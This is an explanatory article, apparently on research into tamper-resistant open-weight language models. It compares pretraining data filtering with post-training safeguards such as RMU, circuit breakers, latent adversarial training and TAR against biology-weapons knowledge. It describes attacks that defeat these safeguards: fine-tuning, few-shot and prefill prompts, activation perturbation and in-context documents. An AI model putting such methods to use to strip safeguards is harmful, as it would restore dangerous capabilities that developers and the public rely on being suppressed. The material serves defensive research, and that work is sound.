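# Combining pretraining data filtering with post-training safeguards against tampering

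## What are pretraining filtering, post-training safeguards and tampering?

Pretraining data filtering and post-training safeguards are two ways to keep a language model from supplying hazardous knowledge, such as the laboratory knowledge needed to make biological weapons. Filtering removes documents, or single words and word fragments, on the hazardous subject before the model trains on them. A post-training safeguard is any later change to the model that stops it from showing or using such knowledge. The question here is what developers gain by applying both to the same model. It matters most for open-weight models, because anyone can download, run and modify their parameters, and so can try to undo whatever the developer did.

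Developers build a language model in two broad stages. In the first, pretraining, the model learns to predict the next token (a word or a piece of one) across a very large body of text, and it picks up most of its factual knowledge. O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) provide most of the direct evidence on combined defences in *Deep Ignorance*. They pretrained 6.9-billion-parameter models on 500 billion tokens of web text (about 410 million documents), then on another 50 billion tokens with a higher share of scientific and instructional text in a final phase called annealing.

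Post-training uses far less data than pretraining and teaches the model to follow instructions, hold a conversation and decline certain requests. In *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, Rathi and Radford (2026) say that pretraining gives a model capabilities more or less indiscriminately, and post-training brings them out in a form people can use. If they are right, a developer who waits until post-training to address a hazardous capability is dealing with one the model already has.

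### Open weights and what an attacker can change

Everything a model has learned is stored in its weights, the billions of numbers that training adjusts. A company that serves a model over the internet keeps the weights on its own machines. It can screen prompts and answers with separate classifiers, monitor for misuse, block customers and replace a faulty version. Casper, O'Brien and colleagues (2026), in *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management*, compare two OpenAI releases. After outside evaluators found an April 2025 update of GPT-4o excessively sycophantic, OpenAI restored the previous version. It could not do this with gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model with over three million monthly downloads when they wrote. Existing copies stay in circulation, no central party can monitor their use, and users can leave out a content filter that ships alongside the weights.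 Only safeguards inside the weights have a chance of lasting, though users can alter the weights too.

Tampering means changing a model's weights or its internal activations (the intermediate values it computes between prompt and answer), rather than just its prompt. *Model Tampering Attacks Enable More Rigorous Evaluations of LLM Capabilities* (Che et al., 2025) and *TamperBench* (2026), a toolkit for stress-testing open-weight models, both use this definition.

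Some attacks need no tampering. An attacker can manipulate the prompt, for instance by putting solved examples before the real question. O'Brien and colleagues used 16 such examples. An attacker can also add hazardous documents to the context, the text a model reads before it answers, or connect the model to a search tool that fetches them.

Someone who holds the weights can also perturb the hidden activations while the model runs, or train the model further. Adversarial fine-tuning trains the model on hazardous-domain text to obtain the unwanted capability. Benign fine-tuning trains it on unrelated text. This belongs in the threat model because organisations routinely adapt open models to their own documents, which can unintentionally weaken a safeguard. Attackers can also use several methods in sequence. In a staged attack, they first fine-tune the model and then supply hazardous documents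 in its context.

Nobody in this literature expects a safeguard to survive unlimited effort. Casper and colleagues accept that enough fine-tuning on enough data can undo any model's safeguards, so the practical aim is to make this onerous. For this reason, EleutherAI, the research group that trained the filtered models, separates tamper resistance from "tamper-robustness" in its plain-language post *Deep Ignorance*, and hopes that resistance will be enough against people with little data. The need for computing power is a weak barrier. The longest fine-tuning attack that O'Brien and colleagues ran took about 17 hours on two data-centre processors, and they concede that anyone able to run 100 steps can almost certainly run thousands more.

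### Knowledge never acquired, and knowledge suppressed

If pretraining filtering works, the model never learns the filtered knowledge, whereas a post-training safeguard suppresses knowledge that is already in the model's weights. EleutherAI gives the example that a model that doesn't know how to make a bomb is unlikely to help someone make one, even if it never refuses a request.

Post-training safeguards include refusal training, which teaches a model to decline harmful requests even when it knows the answers. Unlearning tries to remove the harmful knowledge. A standard unlearning method is RMU (Representation Misdirection for Unlearning), which pushes the model's activations on hazardous text towards a random vector. Circuit breaking (CB) moves those activations away from their original direction. Latent adversarial training (LAT) makes a safeguard more robust by training it while an adversary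 perturbs the model's activations.

This difference suggests that filtered models should be harder to tamper with. A little fine-tuning may bring back knowledge that is still in the weights, whereas an attacker has to teach a filtered model the subject. O'Brien and colleagues suspect that post-training methods rarely change a model's internal representations deeply enough to prevent recovery, and Rathi and Radford consider a capability extremely hard to remove once a pretrained model has it.

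In practice, filtering may not keep a model from acquiring the targeted knowledge, because filters miss documents and models can learn a good deal from small amounts of text. Rathi and Radford cite GPT-2, an early OpenAI model, as part of their case for filtering single tokens instead of whole documents. GPT-2's English training documents contained only occasional French phrases, yet its developers could get it to produce basic French.

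Glarou and Jaggi (2026) point out in *DETER* that filtering also gives the model no explicit signal about how to behave on the subject it has missed. To address this, they use some of the removed documents as negative examples, training the model at intervals during pretraining not to predict them. Because this happens during pretraining, it is not a post-training safeguard in the sense used here. However, they present it as a second layer of defence on top of filtering, so it is relevant to combining filtering with other defences.

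### How one filter works

The filtering pipeline of O'Brien and colleagues starts with a blocklist of 6,178 terms, which takes little compute to apply, followed by a more careful stage. They had Llama 3.3 70B, an open-weight model from Meta, extract scientific keywords from 15,231 expert-selected papers on risky biology and then check each keyword again for relevance. They kept a term only if at least 40% of its occurrences were in papers on risky biology rather than general biology papers. The list is still broad. It includes "microcephaly", "memory b cells" and ordinary laboratory supplies as well as the names of viruses. A document with fewer than two of the terms goes straight into the training data, as 91.58% of the pretraining documents did.

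The remaining documents go to a classifier, the small language model ModernBERT-Large, which the team fine-tuned on 198,184 examples. The expert-selected examples were nearly all scientific papers, but the web contains many other kinds of text, so the team also had a language model rewrite papers as lecture transcripts, exams and articles. The classifier reads long documents in chunks, and the team excludes the whole document if any chunk scores above the threshold.

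Looking up strings takes almost no compute, and the classifier processes less than a tenth of the text. With both stages used throughout, the pipeline took about 2.62 × 10²⁰ floating-point operations, or 0.83% of the 3.14 × 10²² used to train the model. Around half of the pipeline's operations were used to generate synthetic data with Llama.

The "strong" filter is simpler than the "weak" one. It omits the classifier and discards every document with two or more blocklisted terms, which removes 8.42% of the pretraining documents and 9.36% of the annealing documents. The "weak" filter treats the pretraining data the same way but applies both the blocklist and the classifier to the annealing data, where it removes 4.96% of documents. The blocklist alone produces many false positives. On a test set of labelled papers and web pages, it caught 98% of the documents it was meant to catch, but only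 44% of the documents it flagged should have been flagged. The filtered and unfiltered models had the same architecture and settings and each trained on a total of 550 billion tokens, so differences between them can be attributed to the data.

### Two yardsticks of tamper resistance

Tamper resistance is how much modification, usually fine-tuning, it takes to obtain the unwanted capability. To measure it, researchers either give the attacker a fixed amount of resources and record the outcome, or choose an outcome and record the resources needed to reach it.

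O'Brien and colleagues fix the attack budget at 10,000 steps, or 305 million tokens, of fine-tuning on hazardous-domain papers, and track each model's accuracy on a benchmark. By EleutherAI's criterion, filtering counts as tamper-resistant if the filtered model's score after the attack is still below that of the unfiltered model. But the evaluator chooses the budget, and a model that resists 10,000 steps of fine-tuning may not resist 20,000. *A Few Steps Further* (2026), which re-examines six defences against malicious fine-tuning, points out that the developer settles the defence before release, while the attacker decides afterwards how long to train.

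The alternative starts from loss, a measure of how badly a model predicts text. For a held-out text of $N$ tokens, the loss of a model with weights $\theta$ is

$$L(\theta) = -\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \log p_\theta(x_i \mid x_1, \dots, x_{i-1}),$$

so a model that gives high probability to each token that actually comes next has a low loss. Let $L^*$ be the loss, on hazardous-domain text, of a model that trained on unfiltered data, and let $\theta_n$ be the defended model's weights after fine-tuning on $n$ tokens. Its resistance is then

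$$T = \min\{\,n : L(\theta_n) \le L^*\,\},$$

the number of tokens at which the attacker has caught up with a model that no one ever filtered. Rathi and Radford measured fine-tuning to parity in this way, with medicine as a harmless stand-in for a hazardous subject. Glarou and Jaggi also divide $T$ by its value for a model with filtering alone. A ratio of 1 means that the second layer added nothing, and a ratio of 3 means that the attacker needs three times as many tokens. Both teams give the attacker the learning rate that gets there soonest. The measure does away with the arbitrary stopping point, but predicting medical prose as well as the unfiltered model does is not quite the same as being able to answer medical questions.

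How strong filtering looks depends on the measure used. The filtered models of O'Brien and colleagues were still below the unfiltered baseline after 305 million tokens of attack. The largest filtered model of Glarou and Jaggi, with about a billion parameters, reached parity after only 0.10 million. The two studies differ in subject, model size and metric, so their results are compatible but not directly comparable. Casper and colleagues list tokens, steps, compute and effort as competing units and describe evaluation in the field as a patchwork. *TamperBench* is one attempt at a common standard, with nine attacks on 21 open-weight models.

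### WMDP-Bio and its shortcuts

Most of the accuracy figures come from WMDP-Bio, the biology part of the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy benchmark. In *The WMDP Benchmark*, Li, Pan and colleagues (2024) wanted a public test that would not spread dangerous information. Academics and technical consultants therefore wrote four-choice questions about knowledge that is a precursor to, closely related to, or a component of hazardous knowledge, and at least two experts from different organisations checked each question. A low score suggests that a model lacks the knowledge to help with misuse, but a high score is weaker evidence that it can help, because it may be unable to combine the facts into a working sequence of steps.

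The full set, which also covers cybersecurity and chemistry, has 4,157 questions and cost over $200,000 to develop. O'Brien and colleagues cite that sum when they argue that attackers may be limited more by the supply of good fine-tuning data than by computing power. The figure is rather loose evidence for this, because Li and colleagues spent the money on writing questions in three subjects, whereas the attack uses a collection of existing scientific papers.

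Models can also answer multiple-choice questions correctly without knowing the subject. Random guessing yields 25%, but O'Brien and colleagues found that always choosing the longest answer yields 46%. Three other language models got between 50% and 55% right when shown the four options without the question. The team therefore removed the 405 questions that all three had answered correctly without seeing the question, and kept the other 868 as a "robust" subset. They also made a "cloze" subset of 1,076 questions in which the model never sees the options together. The evaluator computes the probability the model assigns to each answer separately, adjusts for length and counts the most probable answer as the model's choice. The table gives accuracy in per cent before any attack.

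| Questions | Number | Unfiltered model | Strong filter | Weak filter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All of WMDP-Bio | 1,273 | 52.8 | 39.9 | 41.2 |
| Shortcut questions | 405 | 73.3 | 49.1 | 56.8 |
| Robust subset | 868 | 43.2 | 34.7 | 33.9 |
| Cloze subset | 1,076 | 36.3 | 24.4 | 26.8 |

Filtering lowers the model's score to chance on the cloze questions, but on the robust multiple-choice questions the score stays nine or ten points above chance, perhaps because screening the questions missed some clues in the answer options. A claim that a model is "ignorant" of the subject therefore depends partly on the test's format, and the same caution applies to scores after an attack.

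### What a second layer could add

In safety engineering, defence in depth means using several safeguards so that one may stop what another misses. Adding a second safeguard to a filtered model could have any of three effects, and the effect may differ between attacks.

Adding a post-training safeguard could protect against an attack that filtering misses. The obvious candidate is putting hazardous documents in the prompt, since a model can repeat facts from them that it never learned. Researchers test whether the safeguard helps by asking the same kind of question "closed-book", without help, and "open-book", with a passage containing the answer in the prompt.

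It could also make an attack that filtering already resists harder to carry out. This would show up as a larger $T$, or as a lower benchmark score after the same amount of fine-tuning. Such a gain can be large as a ratio but still add little to the money or time an attacker needs.

Adding a post-training safeguard to a filtered model could also provide no extra protection. An attacker already has to fine-tune the model to teach it the missing subject. If that training also removes the safeguard, the attack takes no more work than it would against a model protected by filtering alone.

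## How do post-training safeguards act on a model that never learned the hazard?

If filtering has kept most of the hazardous knowledge out of a model, what a post-training safeguard would change depends on the method's loss function, the quantity that training tries to reduce, and on whether that quantity starts out high in such a model.

Most of these methods train on a forget set, which is text from the hazardous domain, and a retain set, which is ordinary text on which the model should work as before. Several also compare activations, the vectors that each layer of the model computes for each token. Below, $h_\theta(t)$ is the activation of token $t$ at a chosen layer of the model in training, whose weights are $\theta$, and $h_0(t)$ is the activation of the same token at that layer in a frozen copy of the original model.

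### RMU

RMU comes from Li and colleagues, who wanted an unlearning method to go with their benchmark. In each training step, the developer runs a forget passage and a retain passage through the model. On the forget passage, the loss measures how far each activation is from a random target vector. On the retain passage, it measures how far each activation has moved from its place in the frozen copy. The weight update then reduces both distances. In the notation used here, the formula in *An Adversarial Perspective on Machine Unlearning for AI Safety* (2024) is

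$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{RMU}}(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{x \sim D_f}\left[\frac{1}{L_x}\sum_{t \in x} \lVert h_\theta(t) - c\,u \rVert_2^2\right] + \alpha\,\mathbb{E}_{x \sim D_r}\left[\frac{1}{L_x}\sum_{t \in x} \lVert h_\theta(t) - h_0(t) \rVert_2^2\right].$$

$D_f$ and $D_r$ are the forget and retain sets, $\mathbb{E}$ is the average over passages $x$ from a set, and $L_x$ is the number of tokens in a passage. The double bars with the exponent 2 mean squared distance. The vector $u$ is a unit vector in a random direction, $c$ sets the size of the target, and $\alpha$ weights the retain term. The developer draws $u$ once and keeps it for the whole run. *Improving LLM Unlearning Robustness via Random Perturbations* (2025) describes sampling each coordinate of $u$ between 0 and 1.

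Li and colleagues calculate the loss at a single layer and update only that layer and the two before it, which saves enough memory to run the method on a 34-billion-parameter model. Their forget set for biology consists of papers that the question writers had used for WMDP-Bio. They chose general Wikipedia text for the retain set because biology papers tended to bring back the knowledge that the forget term had removed. As a result, the unlearning was less precise, and the model also lost knowledge of introductory virology.

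In one version of their paper, the method is called CUT and uses a calculated direction instead of a random one. This direction is the difference between the model's activations on a prompt that calls it a novice in the subject and on one that calls it an expert. CUT reduced the WMDP-Bio score of Zephyr-7B, a small open-weight chat model, from 65.5% to 29.3%. The model's score on MMLU, a broad test of academic knowledge, fell only from 58.5% to 57.0%.

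RMU remains a baseline, and *Model Unlearning Objectives Vary for Distinct Language Functions* (2026) builds on both RMU and a variant that adjusts $c$ to the size of the original activations. *Feature-Selective Representation Misdirection for Machine Unlearning* (2025) criticises RMU for disturbing activations without regard to which features carry the hazardous knowledge. RMU has also resisted fine-tuning poorly. In *Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs*, Tamirisa, Bharathi and colleagues (2024) applied RMU to Meta's Llama-3-8B and ran 26 fine-tuning attacks on the result. The WMDP-Bio score rose from 31.2% to an average of 64.9% after the attacks, compared with 70.5% for the model without safeguards.

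### Circuit breaking

Zou, Phan and colleagues (2024), in *Improving Alignment and Robustness with Circuit Breakers*, wanted to stop chat models from completing harmful answers, whatever the prompt. They had tried RMU's loss, but training failed to converge. They also saw no need for a random target, since the new activation only had to be useless for the harmful output. So they trained it to be orthogonal (at right angles) to the original one.

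At each step, the developer draws a hazardous passage $x_f$ and an ordinary passage $x_r$ and calculates two losses:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{reroute}} = \mathrm{ReLU}\!\left(\frac{h_0(x_f)\cdot h_\theta(x_f)}{\lVert h_0(x_f)\rVert_2\,\lVert h_\theta(x_f)\rVert_2}\right), \qquad \mathcal{L}_{\text{retain}} = \lVert h_0(x_r) - h_\theta(x_r)\rVert_2.$$

The fraction is the cosine of the angle between the old and the new activation: 1 if they point the same way, 0 if they are at right angles and −1 if they are opposite. ReLU turns negative numbers into 0, so training gains nothing by pushing past a right angle. The total at step $s$ of $S$ is

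$$\mathcal{L} = \beta\left(1 - \frac{s}{2S}\right)\mathcal{L}_{\text{reroute}} + \beta\,\frac{s}{2S}\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{retain}},$$

where $\beta$ sets the overall scale. Rerouting gets almost all the weight at first, and by the last step the two terms count equally. Zou and colleagues leave the original weights alone and train low-rank adapters, small matrices whose output the model adds to that of its own layers.

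As an example with invented numbers, suppose activations have two coordinates instead of thousands, with $\beta = 10$ and $S = 100$. The original model's activation is (3, 4) on a hazardous passage and (1, 2) on an ordinary one.

| Step | New activation, hazardous text | Cosine with (3, 4) | New activation, ordinary text | Distance from (1, 2) | Weights (reroute, retain) | Total loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
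| 1 | (3, 4) | 1 | (1, 2) | 0 | 9.95, 0.05 | 9.95 |
| 50 | (5, 0) | 0.6 | (1, 2.2) | 0.2 | 7.5, 2.5 | 5.0 |
| 100 | (4, −3) | 0 | (1.3, 2.4) | 0.5 | 5, 5 | 2.5 |

In the last row the cosine is $(3 \times 4 + 4 \times (-3)) / (5 \times 5) = 0$. Rerouting has moved the activation on ordinary text by 0.5, which is now the entire loss. An unchanged model would have a loss of 5 at this point, so rerouting lowers the loss overall, and further training could reduce the remaining 0.5. The loss would be the same if the new hazardous activation were (8, −6), because the cosine doesn't depend on length. Zou and colleagues report that activations often grow much longer once the circuit breaker takes effect.

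In tests by their developers, circuit breakers reduced the average success rate of attacks on Llama-3-8B from 38.1% to 3.8%, with almost no loss of conversational ability. Schwinn (2024), in *Revisiting the Robust Alignment of Circuit Breakers*, later succeeded every time with a modified attack on the numerical form of the prompt, though he cautions that the result may not apply to realistic threats. When Tamirisa and colleagues fine-tuned a model with circuit breakers, it complied with 84.8% of harmful requests, compared with 72.5% for a model with ordinary refusal training under the same attacks.

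Che and colleagues, by contrast, found circuit breaking the most tamper-resistant of the methods they compared. Part of the disagreement may come from the task, because Tamirisa and colleagues measured compliance with requests in this experiment, while Che and colleagues studied suppressed knowledge. O'Brien and colleagues also use circuit breaking to suppress knowledge in their biology models, with adapters at six layers spread through the network.

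### Refusal training

Refusal training has no single origin. Developers usually do it by fine-tuning on examples of refusals or by training on human preferences between answers. The version that matters most here has a term that pulls the model towards a refusal and another that pushes it away from the harmful answer. For a request $x$ with a refusal $y$ and a harmful answer $\tilde{y}$, such a loss can take the form

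$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{refuse}}(\theta) = -\sum_{j}\log p_\theta(y_j \mid x, y_{<j}) \;-\; \sum_{j}\log\bigl(1 - p_\theta(\tilde{y}_j \mid x, \tilde{y}_{<j})\bigr),$$

where $p_\theta(y_j \mid x, y_{<j})$ is the probability that the model gives to token $j$ of the refusal after the request and the tokens before it. The second sum does the same for the harmful answer and grows as the model becomes more likely to write it.

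The refusal training loss depends only on what the model writes, so the internal states behind a harmful answer may survive intact. Zou and colleagues' main objection is that the model can still produce the harmful answer once an attacker gets past the refusal. One common attack writes the first words of the answer for the model. It succeeded 84.9% of the time against Llama-3-8B with refusal training and 3.3% of the time after they added circuit breaking.

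### Latent adversarial training

*Latent Adversarial Training Improves Robustness to Persistent Harmful Behaviors in LLMs* (Sheshadri, Guo et al., 2024) makes the training of an existing safeguard harder. Earlier versions of latent adversarial training perturbed activations only to disrupt the desired response, while this version perturbs them to elicit a specific unwanted response.

Think of the model as two parts, with $f_\theta$ turning a prompt into activations at some layer and $g_\theta$ turning those activations into an output. An inner adversary first looks for a small change $\delta$ to the activations that makes the unwanted output $\tilde{y}_i$ as likely as possible. The developer then updates the weights so that the model gives the wanted output $y_i$ even with that change in place:

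$$\delta_i^{*} = \arg\min_{\lVert\delta\rVert_2 \le \epsilon} \ell\bigl(g_\theta(f_\theta(x_i) + \delta),\, \tilde{y}_i\bigr), \qquad \min_\theta \sum_i \ell\bigl(g_\theta(f_\theta(x_i) + \delta_i^{*}),\, y_i\bigr).$$

The function $\ell$ is the training loss for an output, $x_i$ is the $i$-th prompt, and $\epsilon$ limits the size of the change. Without this limit, the adversary could overwrite the activations completely. Sheshadri and colleagues usually perturb four evenly spaced layers, and only at the prompt's tokens. To combine the method with RMU, they let the adversary make the forget text easier to predict and then apply RMU's loss to the perturbed activations.

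To test how well the result held, they repeatedly fine-tuned each unlearned model on just two documents from the forget set. On average, this closed 74.7% of the gap to the original model for ordinary unlearning methods and 59.9% with LAT. For RMU on biology, the score after the attack was 50.3% without LAT and 43.0% with it, but the standard errors over three runs were about 6 and 7 points, so this difference could be noise. LAT also reduced general ability somewhat (by 1.2 points on MMLU for RMU), and the team found it sensitive to the choice of layers, data and perturbation size. O'Brien and colleagues later found that circuit breaking worked about equally well overall with and without LAT, though the combination did somewhat better against certain prompt attacks.

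### TAR

Tamirisa and colleagues simulated an adversary that changes the model's weights instead of its activations. During training, their method, TAR (Tampering Attack Resistance), fine-tunes the model on hazardous text, as an attacker would, and adjusts the starting weights so that this fine-tuning fails.

The developer first installs an ordinary safeguard. In their biology experiments it maps each token's activations to random noise, much as RMU does. Then comes a loop of 750 steps. In each one, the developer copies the current weights, runs a 64-step fine-tuning attack on the copy, and measures at points along the way how well the attack is going. These measurements yield a gradient (the direction in which to change the weights), which the developer applies to the weights from before the attack. The objective is

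$$\min_\theta\; \lambda_{\text{TR}}\,\mathbb{E}_{A \sim \mathcal{A}}\bigl[\mathcal{L}_{\text{TR}}(A(\theta); D_f)\bigr] + \lambda_{\text{retain}}\,\mathbb{E}_{x \sim D_r}\bigl[L(\theta; x) + \lVert h_\theta(x) - h_G(x)\rVert_2^2\bigr].$$

$\mathcal{A}$ is the set of simulated attacks, and $A(\theta)$ is the weights after attack $A$. In the retain term, $L(\theta; x)$ is the next-token loss on ordinary text, and $h_G$ is the activation just after the first safeguard was applied. The two $\lambda$ factors balance resistance against general ability.

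The tamper-resistance loss $\mathcal{L}_{\text{TR}}$ took some finding. An obvious choice is to make the attacked model predict hazardous text as badly as possible. When the team tried this, the model learned to make the attacker's loss explode for the first few steps, after which the attack proceeded normally. They had more success with entropy, a measure of how evenly the model spreads its probability over all possible next tokens:

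$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{TR}} = \sum_{v} p(v)\log p(v),$$

averaged over the tokens of the text, where $p(v)$ is the attacked model's probability for token $v$. This is the negative of entropy, so making it small drives the attacked model towards guessing uniformly. With this loss the attack made no progress at any of the 64 steps.

The TAR model averaged 35.2% on the 26 attacks that took the RMU model back to 64.9%. The first safeguard without the simulated attacks averaged 61.6%, so the gain comes from simulating attacks. Benign fine-tuning on economics texts raised the model's economics score by 5 points and its WMDP-Bio score by only 2. But TAR also reduced accuracy on unrelated MMLU subjects, from 67.3% to 54.7% in the biology experiment and by an average of 10.6 points across biology, chemistry and cybersecurity. With a smaller $\lambda_{\text{TR}}$, the model scored 62.5% on the unrelated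 subjects, but its average after the attacks rose to 39.9%.

Later work weakened these results. Most of the attacks had run for 500 steps, but a 2024 re-evaluation by Qi and colleagues found that at 1,000 steps the outcome depended on the order of the attacker's data. Tamirisa and colleagues confirmed this and traced the discrepancy to a fault in a software library, which had caused their tests to reuse data orders from training. They also found that their retain set contained a good deal of hazardous text, which had left the model open to attacks through the prompt. Retraining on clean data removed that weakness.

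### What is left to act on in a filtered model

Circuit breaking and RMU both need text from the hazardous domain to train on, but they don't need a model that has learned what the text says. A filtered model that receives a virology paper still produces activations, using what it has learned about English and general biology. In the first row of the worked example, the cosine is 1 because the two copies of the model are still identical, and this would be true whatever the vector (3, 4) stood for. Circuit breaking therefore starts from the same rerouting loss in a filtered model as in an unfiltered one. RMU can also change a filtered model's activations, since there is no reason to expect them to be near the random target already.

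If this is right, the safeguard disrupts a filtered model's use of information in the prompt more than its recall of learned knowledge. For RMU, this is an inference from the loss, with some support from the method's behaviour in unfiltered models. *An Adversarial Perspective on Machine Unlearning for AI Safety* describes RMU as very sensitive to keywords. Once a hazardous concept appears in the prompt, the model's activations are distorted on every later prompt token. A model only has to recognise the topic to react this way, which requires far less knowledge than understanding the subject. Circuit breaking has been tested directly. O'Brien and colleagues added it to filtered models and found that they then struggled with biology questions even when the prompt contained the answer. Filtered models without circuit breaking could use the answer in the prompt.

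Refusal training can also work without the knowledge, because it links a kind of request to a kind of response. A model can learn to decline questions about enhancing a virus from the wording of the questions. However, the loss term that pushes the model away from harmful answers should have less effect on a filtered model, which should more often give harmful tokens a low probability, at least for the technical details. The term contributes $-\log(1-p)$ for each token, where $p$ is the probability the model gives the harmful token. This is about 2.3 when $p$ is 0.9 but only 0.1 when $p$ is 0.1. Gradient ascent, an unlearning method that Sheshadri and colleagues also tested, relies entirely on this kind of term to make a model forget, so it is probably a poor choice for a second layer.

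LAT's effect on a filtered model is harder to predict. Its adversary searches for a perturbation that elicits hazardous text, and a filtered model has less hazardous knowledge to draw out, so the training might only expose it to weak attacks. But the perturbation can itself supply some of the missing knowledge, and the outer loss may still be that of RMU or circuit breaking, which doesn't depend on the model knowing the hazard. The results of O'Brien and colleagues can't settle this, since LAT added little to circuit breaking in their unfiltered models either.

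Adding a post-training safeguard also means showing the model some of the text that the filter removed. RMU and circuit breaking don't reward the model for predicting that text, so there is no obvious way they would teach it. But if the loss on the retain set includes ordinary next-token prediction, as TAR's does, contamination of the kind that Tamirisa and colleagues found would teach a filtered model some of the material that the developer had excluded. The retain set therefore needs filtering too.

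O'Brien and colleagues had a language model rewrite hazardous-domain papers with false information and mixed these into the annealing data, hoping to make filtered models even less knowledgeable. Instead, the models' scores on the biology benchmark often went up. The team suspects that the false papers made the models familiar enough with biology to exploit clues in the questions. The experiment used ordinary next-token training, so it doesn't show that circuit breaking has the same effect, but it is a reason to measure a filtered model's closed-book score again after adding any safeguard that uses such text.

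### Why O'Brien and colleagues left out TAR

O'Brien and colleagues chose circuit breaking because it did well in Che and colleagues' comparison, and added LAT because Sheshadri and colleagues had reported that it modestly improved tamper resistance. They rejected TAR, which they called compute-intensive and delicate. TAR runs for 750 steps, each with 64 steps of simulated fine-tuning, for a total of 48,000 attack steps. Tamirisa and colleagues used eight data-centre processors to run it on a model of 8 billion parameters. The version of LAT that O'Brien and colleagues used needs only four adversarial steps per training step and never has to copy or retrain the weights.

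They also cite Che and colleagues and Qi and colleagues, who found that TAR resisted fine-tuning attacks poorly, made models markedly less fluent and damaged unrelated abilities. That damage would be especially unwelcome in their setting, where filtering had caused no detectable loss of unrelated abilities.

Their last reason for not testing filtering with TAR is that circuit breaking with LAT is algorithmically similar to TAR, apart from how the adversary makes its changes. That difference could matter a good deal for a filtered model. LAT's adversary changes the activations for one prompt, whereas TAR's changes the weights by training on hazardous text, as someone attacking a filtered model has to do. It still isn't clear that TAR would work better. Its 64-step simulated attacks may restore a lot of suppressed knowledge in an ordinary model but teach a filtered one very little, so the defence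 would train against an attack much weaker than the real one. Longer simulated attacks would need even more compute. The study's results for circuit breaking with LAT therefore don't show how well filtering with TAR would work.

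## Which attacks does each layer stop, alone and combined?

O'Brien and colleagues ran the main experiment on combined defences, which they released in August 2025 and published in 2026 at ICLR, a machine-learning conference. They started from their three 6.9-billion-parameter models, one without filtering, one with the strong filter and one with the weak filter. They kept a plain copy of each, made a second copy with circuit breaking (CB), and made a third with circuit breaking and latent adversarial training (CB+LAT). Comparing the nine resulting models shows what each layer does alone and what it adds to the other.

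The paper's list of released models marks a different version of the weak filter as the one tested. That version applies the classifier in both pretraining and annealing. This is probably a mistake, since the team released no circuit-broken copies of that version and its scores match the paper's results less well.

### Scores before any attack

EleutherAI's web page for the unfiltered model, *deep-ignorance-unfiltered*, lists the scores of all nine models before any attack. The table gives accuracy in per cent. On the robust and cloze subsets of WMDP-Bio, lower accuracy is safer and guessing yields 25%. The other columns measure general ability. In LAMBADA the model predicts the last word of a passage, and in HellaSwag it picks the most plausible continuation of an everyday scene.

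| Filter | Safeguard | WMDP-Bio robust | WMDP-Bio cloze | MMLU | LAMBADA | HellaSwag |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | None | 42.97 | 36.34 | 44.92 | 47.08 | 55.75 |
| None | CB | 29.49 | 29.09 | 43.61 | 45.84 | 50.50 |
| None | CB+LAT | 27.42 | 24.44 | 42.73 | 51.85 | 54.92 |
| Weak | None | 33.99 | 26.77 | 44.82 | 54.05 | 55.78 |
| Weak | CB | 25.46 | 26.77 | 41.45 | 53.64 | 54.40 |
| Weak | CB+LAT | 29.95 | 23.88 | 43.52 | 56.01 | 55.84 |
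| Strong | None | 35.37 | 24.44 | 43.21 | 47.29 | 55.90 |
| Strong | CB | 25.00 | 26.12 | 39.45 | 47.56 | 48.03 |
| Strong | CB+LAT | 27.76 | 23.98 | 42.08 | 52.75 | 56.18 |

Small differences in this table mean little. The unfiltered model's score on the robust questions appears as 42.97%, 43.20% and 43.55% in different parts of the paper. There is also sampling error, because a benchmark contains only some of the questions that its writers could have asked. For a model with accuracy $p$ on $n$ questions, the standard error is

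$$\mathrm{SE} = \sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}},$$

which is about 1.5 percentage points for the 868 robust questions when $p$ is between 0.25 and 0.3. The standard error of a difference between two models is then roughly 2 points, or somewhat less because both answer the same questions. A gap of 4 points or less could therefore be chance.

By this standard, circuit breaking clearly lowers the filtered models' scores on the robust questions, by 10.4 points with the strong filter and 8.5 with the weak one. It can't lower their scores on the cloze questions much further, because filtering alone already brings them close to chance.

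The benefit of filtering is less clear for a model that already has a post-training safeguard. Adding the strong filter to a model with CB lowers the robust score from 29.5% to 25.0%, a borderline difference. Adding either filter to a model with CB+LAT doesn't lower it. If developers only had to worry about direct questions, they would have little reason to filter as well, based on these figures.

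A filtered model might also score badly because filtering removed practice with multiple-choice questions along with the biology. To check this, O'Brien and colleagues trained the unfiltered model and the weak-filter model on 98,764 general multiple-choice documents, after screening them with the blocklist. Both models gained about 2 points on the robust questions, so the gap between them barely changed. Lack of practice with the format therefore doesn't explain the filtered model's lower score.

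The suite also includes an "extra weak" filter, which removed only 0.94% of the pretraining documents and 2.02% of the annealing documents. It lowered the cloze score from 36.3% to 29.4%, over half the drop from the strong filter, which removed several times as many documents. Combining such a light filter with circuit breaking might let a developer keep more training data, but this remains untested because the suite contains no circuit-broken copy of the model trained with this filter.

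### The cost to general ability

Filtering alone had little effect on the general benchmarks, but circuit breaking noticeably lowered scores in some models. Combined with the strong filter, circuit breaking reduced MMLU by 3.8 points and HellaSwag, which doesn't test biology, by 7.9. Some of the MMLU loss may come from biology subjects close to the safeguard's target, but O'Brien and colleagues count only four of MMLU's 57 subjects as biological. If every subject counted equally, even a 20-point fall in all four would lower the average by only 1.4 points.

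Latent adversarial training seems to prevent most of this damage in the filtered models. The model with the strong filter and CB+LAT scores 1.1 points below its plain counterpart on MMLU and slightly above it on HellaSwag. All nine models score between 75.3% and 76.9% on PIQA, a test of physical common sense.

EleutherAI also averages the four general benchmarks, and the model with the strong filter and CB+LAT scores higher than the unfiltered one, 56.6% to 56.1%. This lead is entirely due to LAMBADA. The unfiltered model's LAMBADA score fell from 63.0% to 47.1% during annealing alone, so the benchmark is sensitive to changes unrelated to safeguards. Without LAMBADA, the model with both layers averages 57.9% and the unfiltered one 59.0%. The combined defence therefore slightly lowers general performance, by an amount many developers would accept.

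### Prompt attacks

O'Brien and colleagues tested two attacks that change only the prompt, running each three times. They report scores under these and the other attacks only in plots, so the comparisons below are mostly rankings without exact figures. The error bars show the standard deviation between runs.

The few-shot attack puts 16 solved questions before the real one. Filtering gave some protection, but CB and CB+LAT each gave more. Adding either of them to a filtered model made it more resistant.

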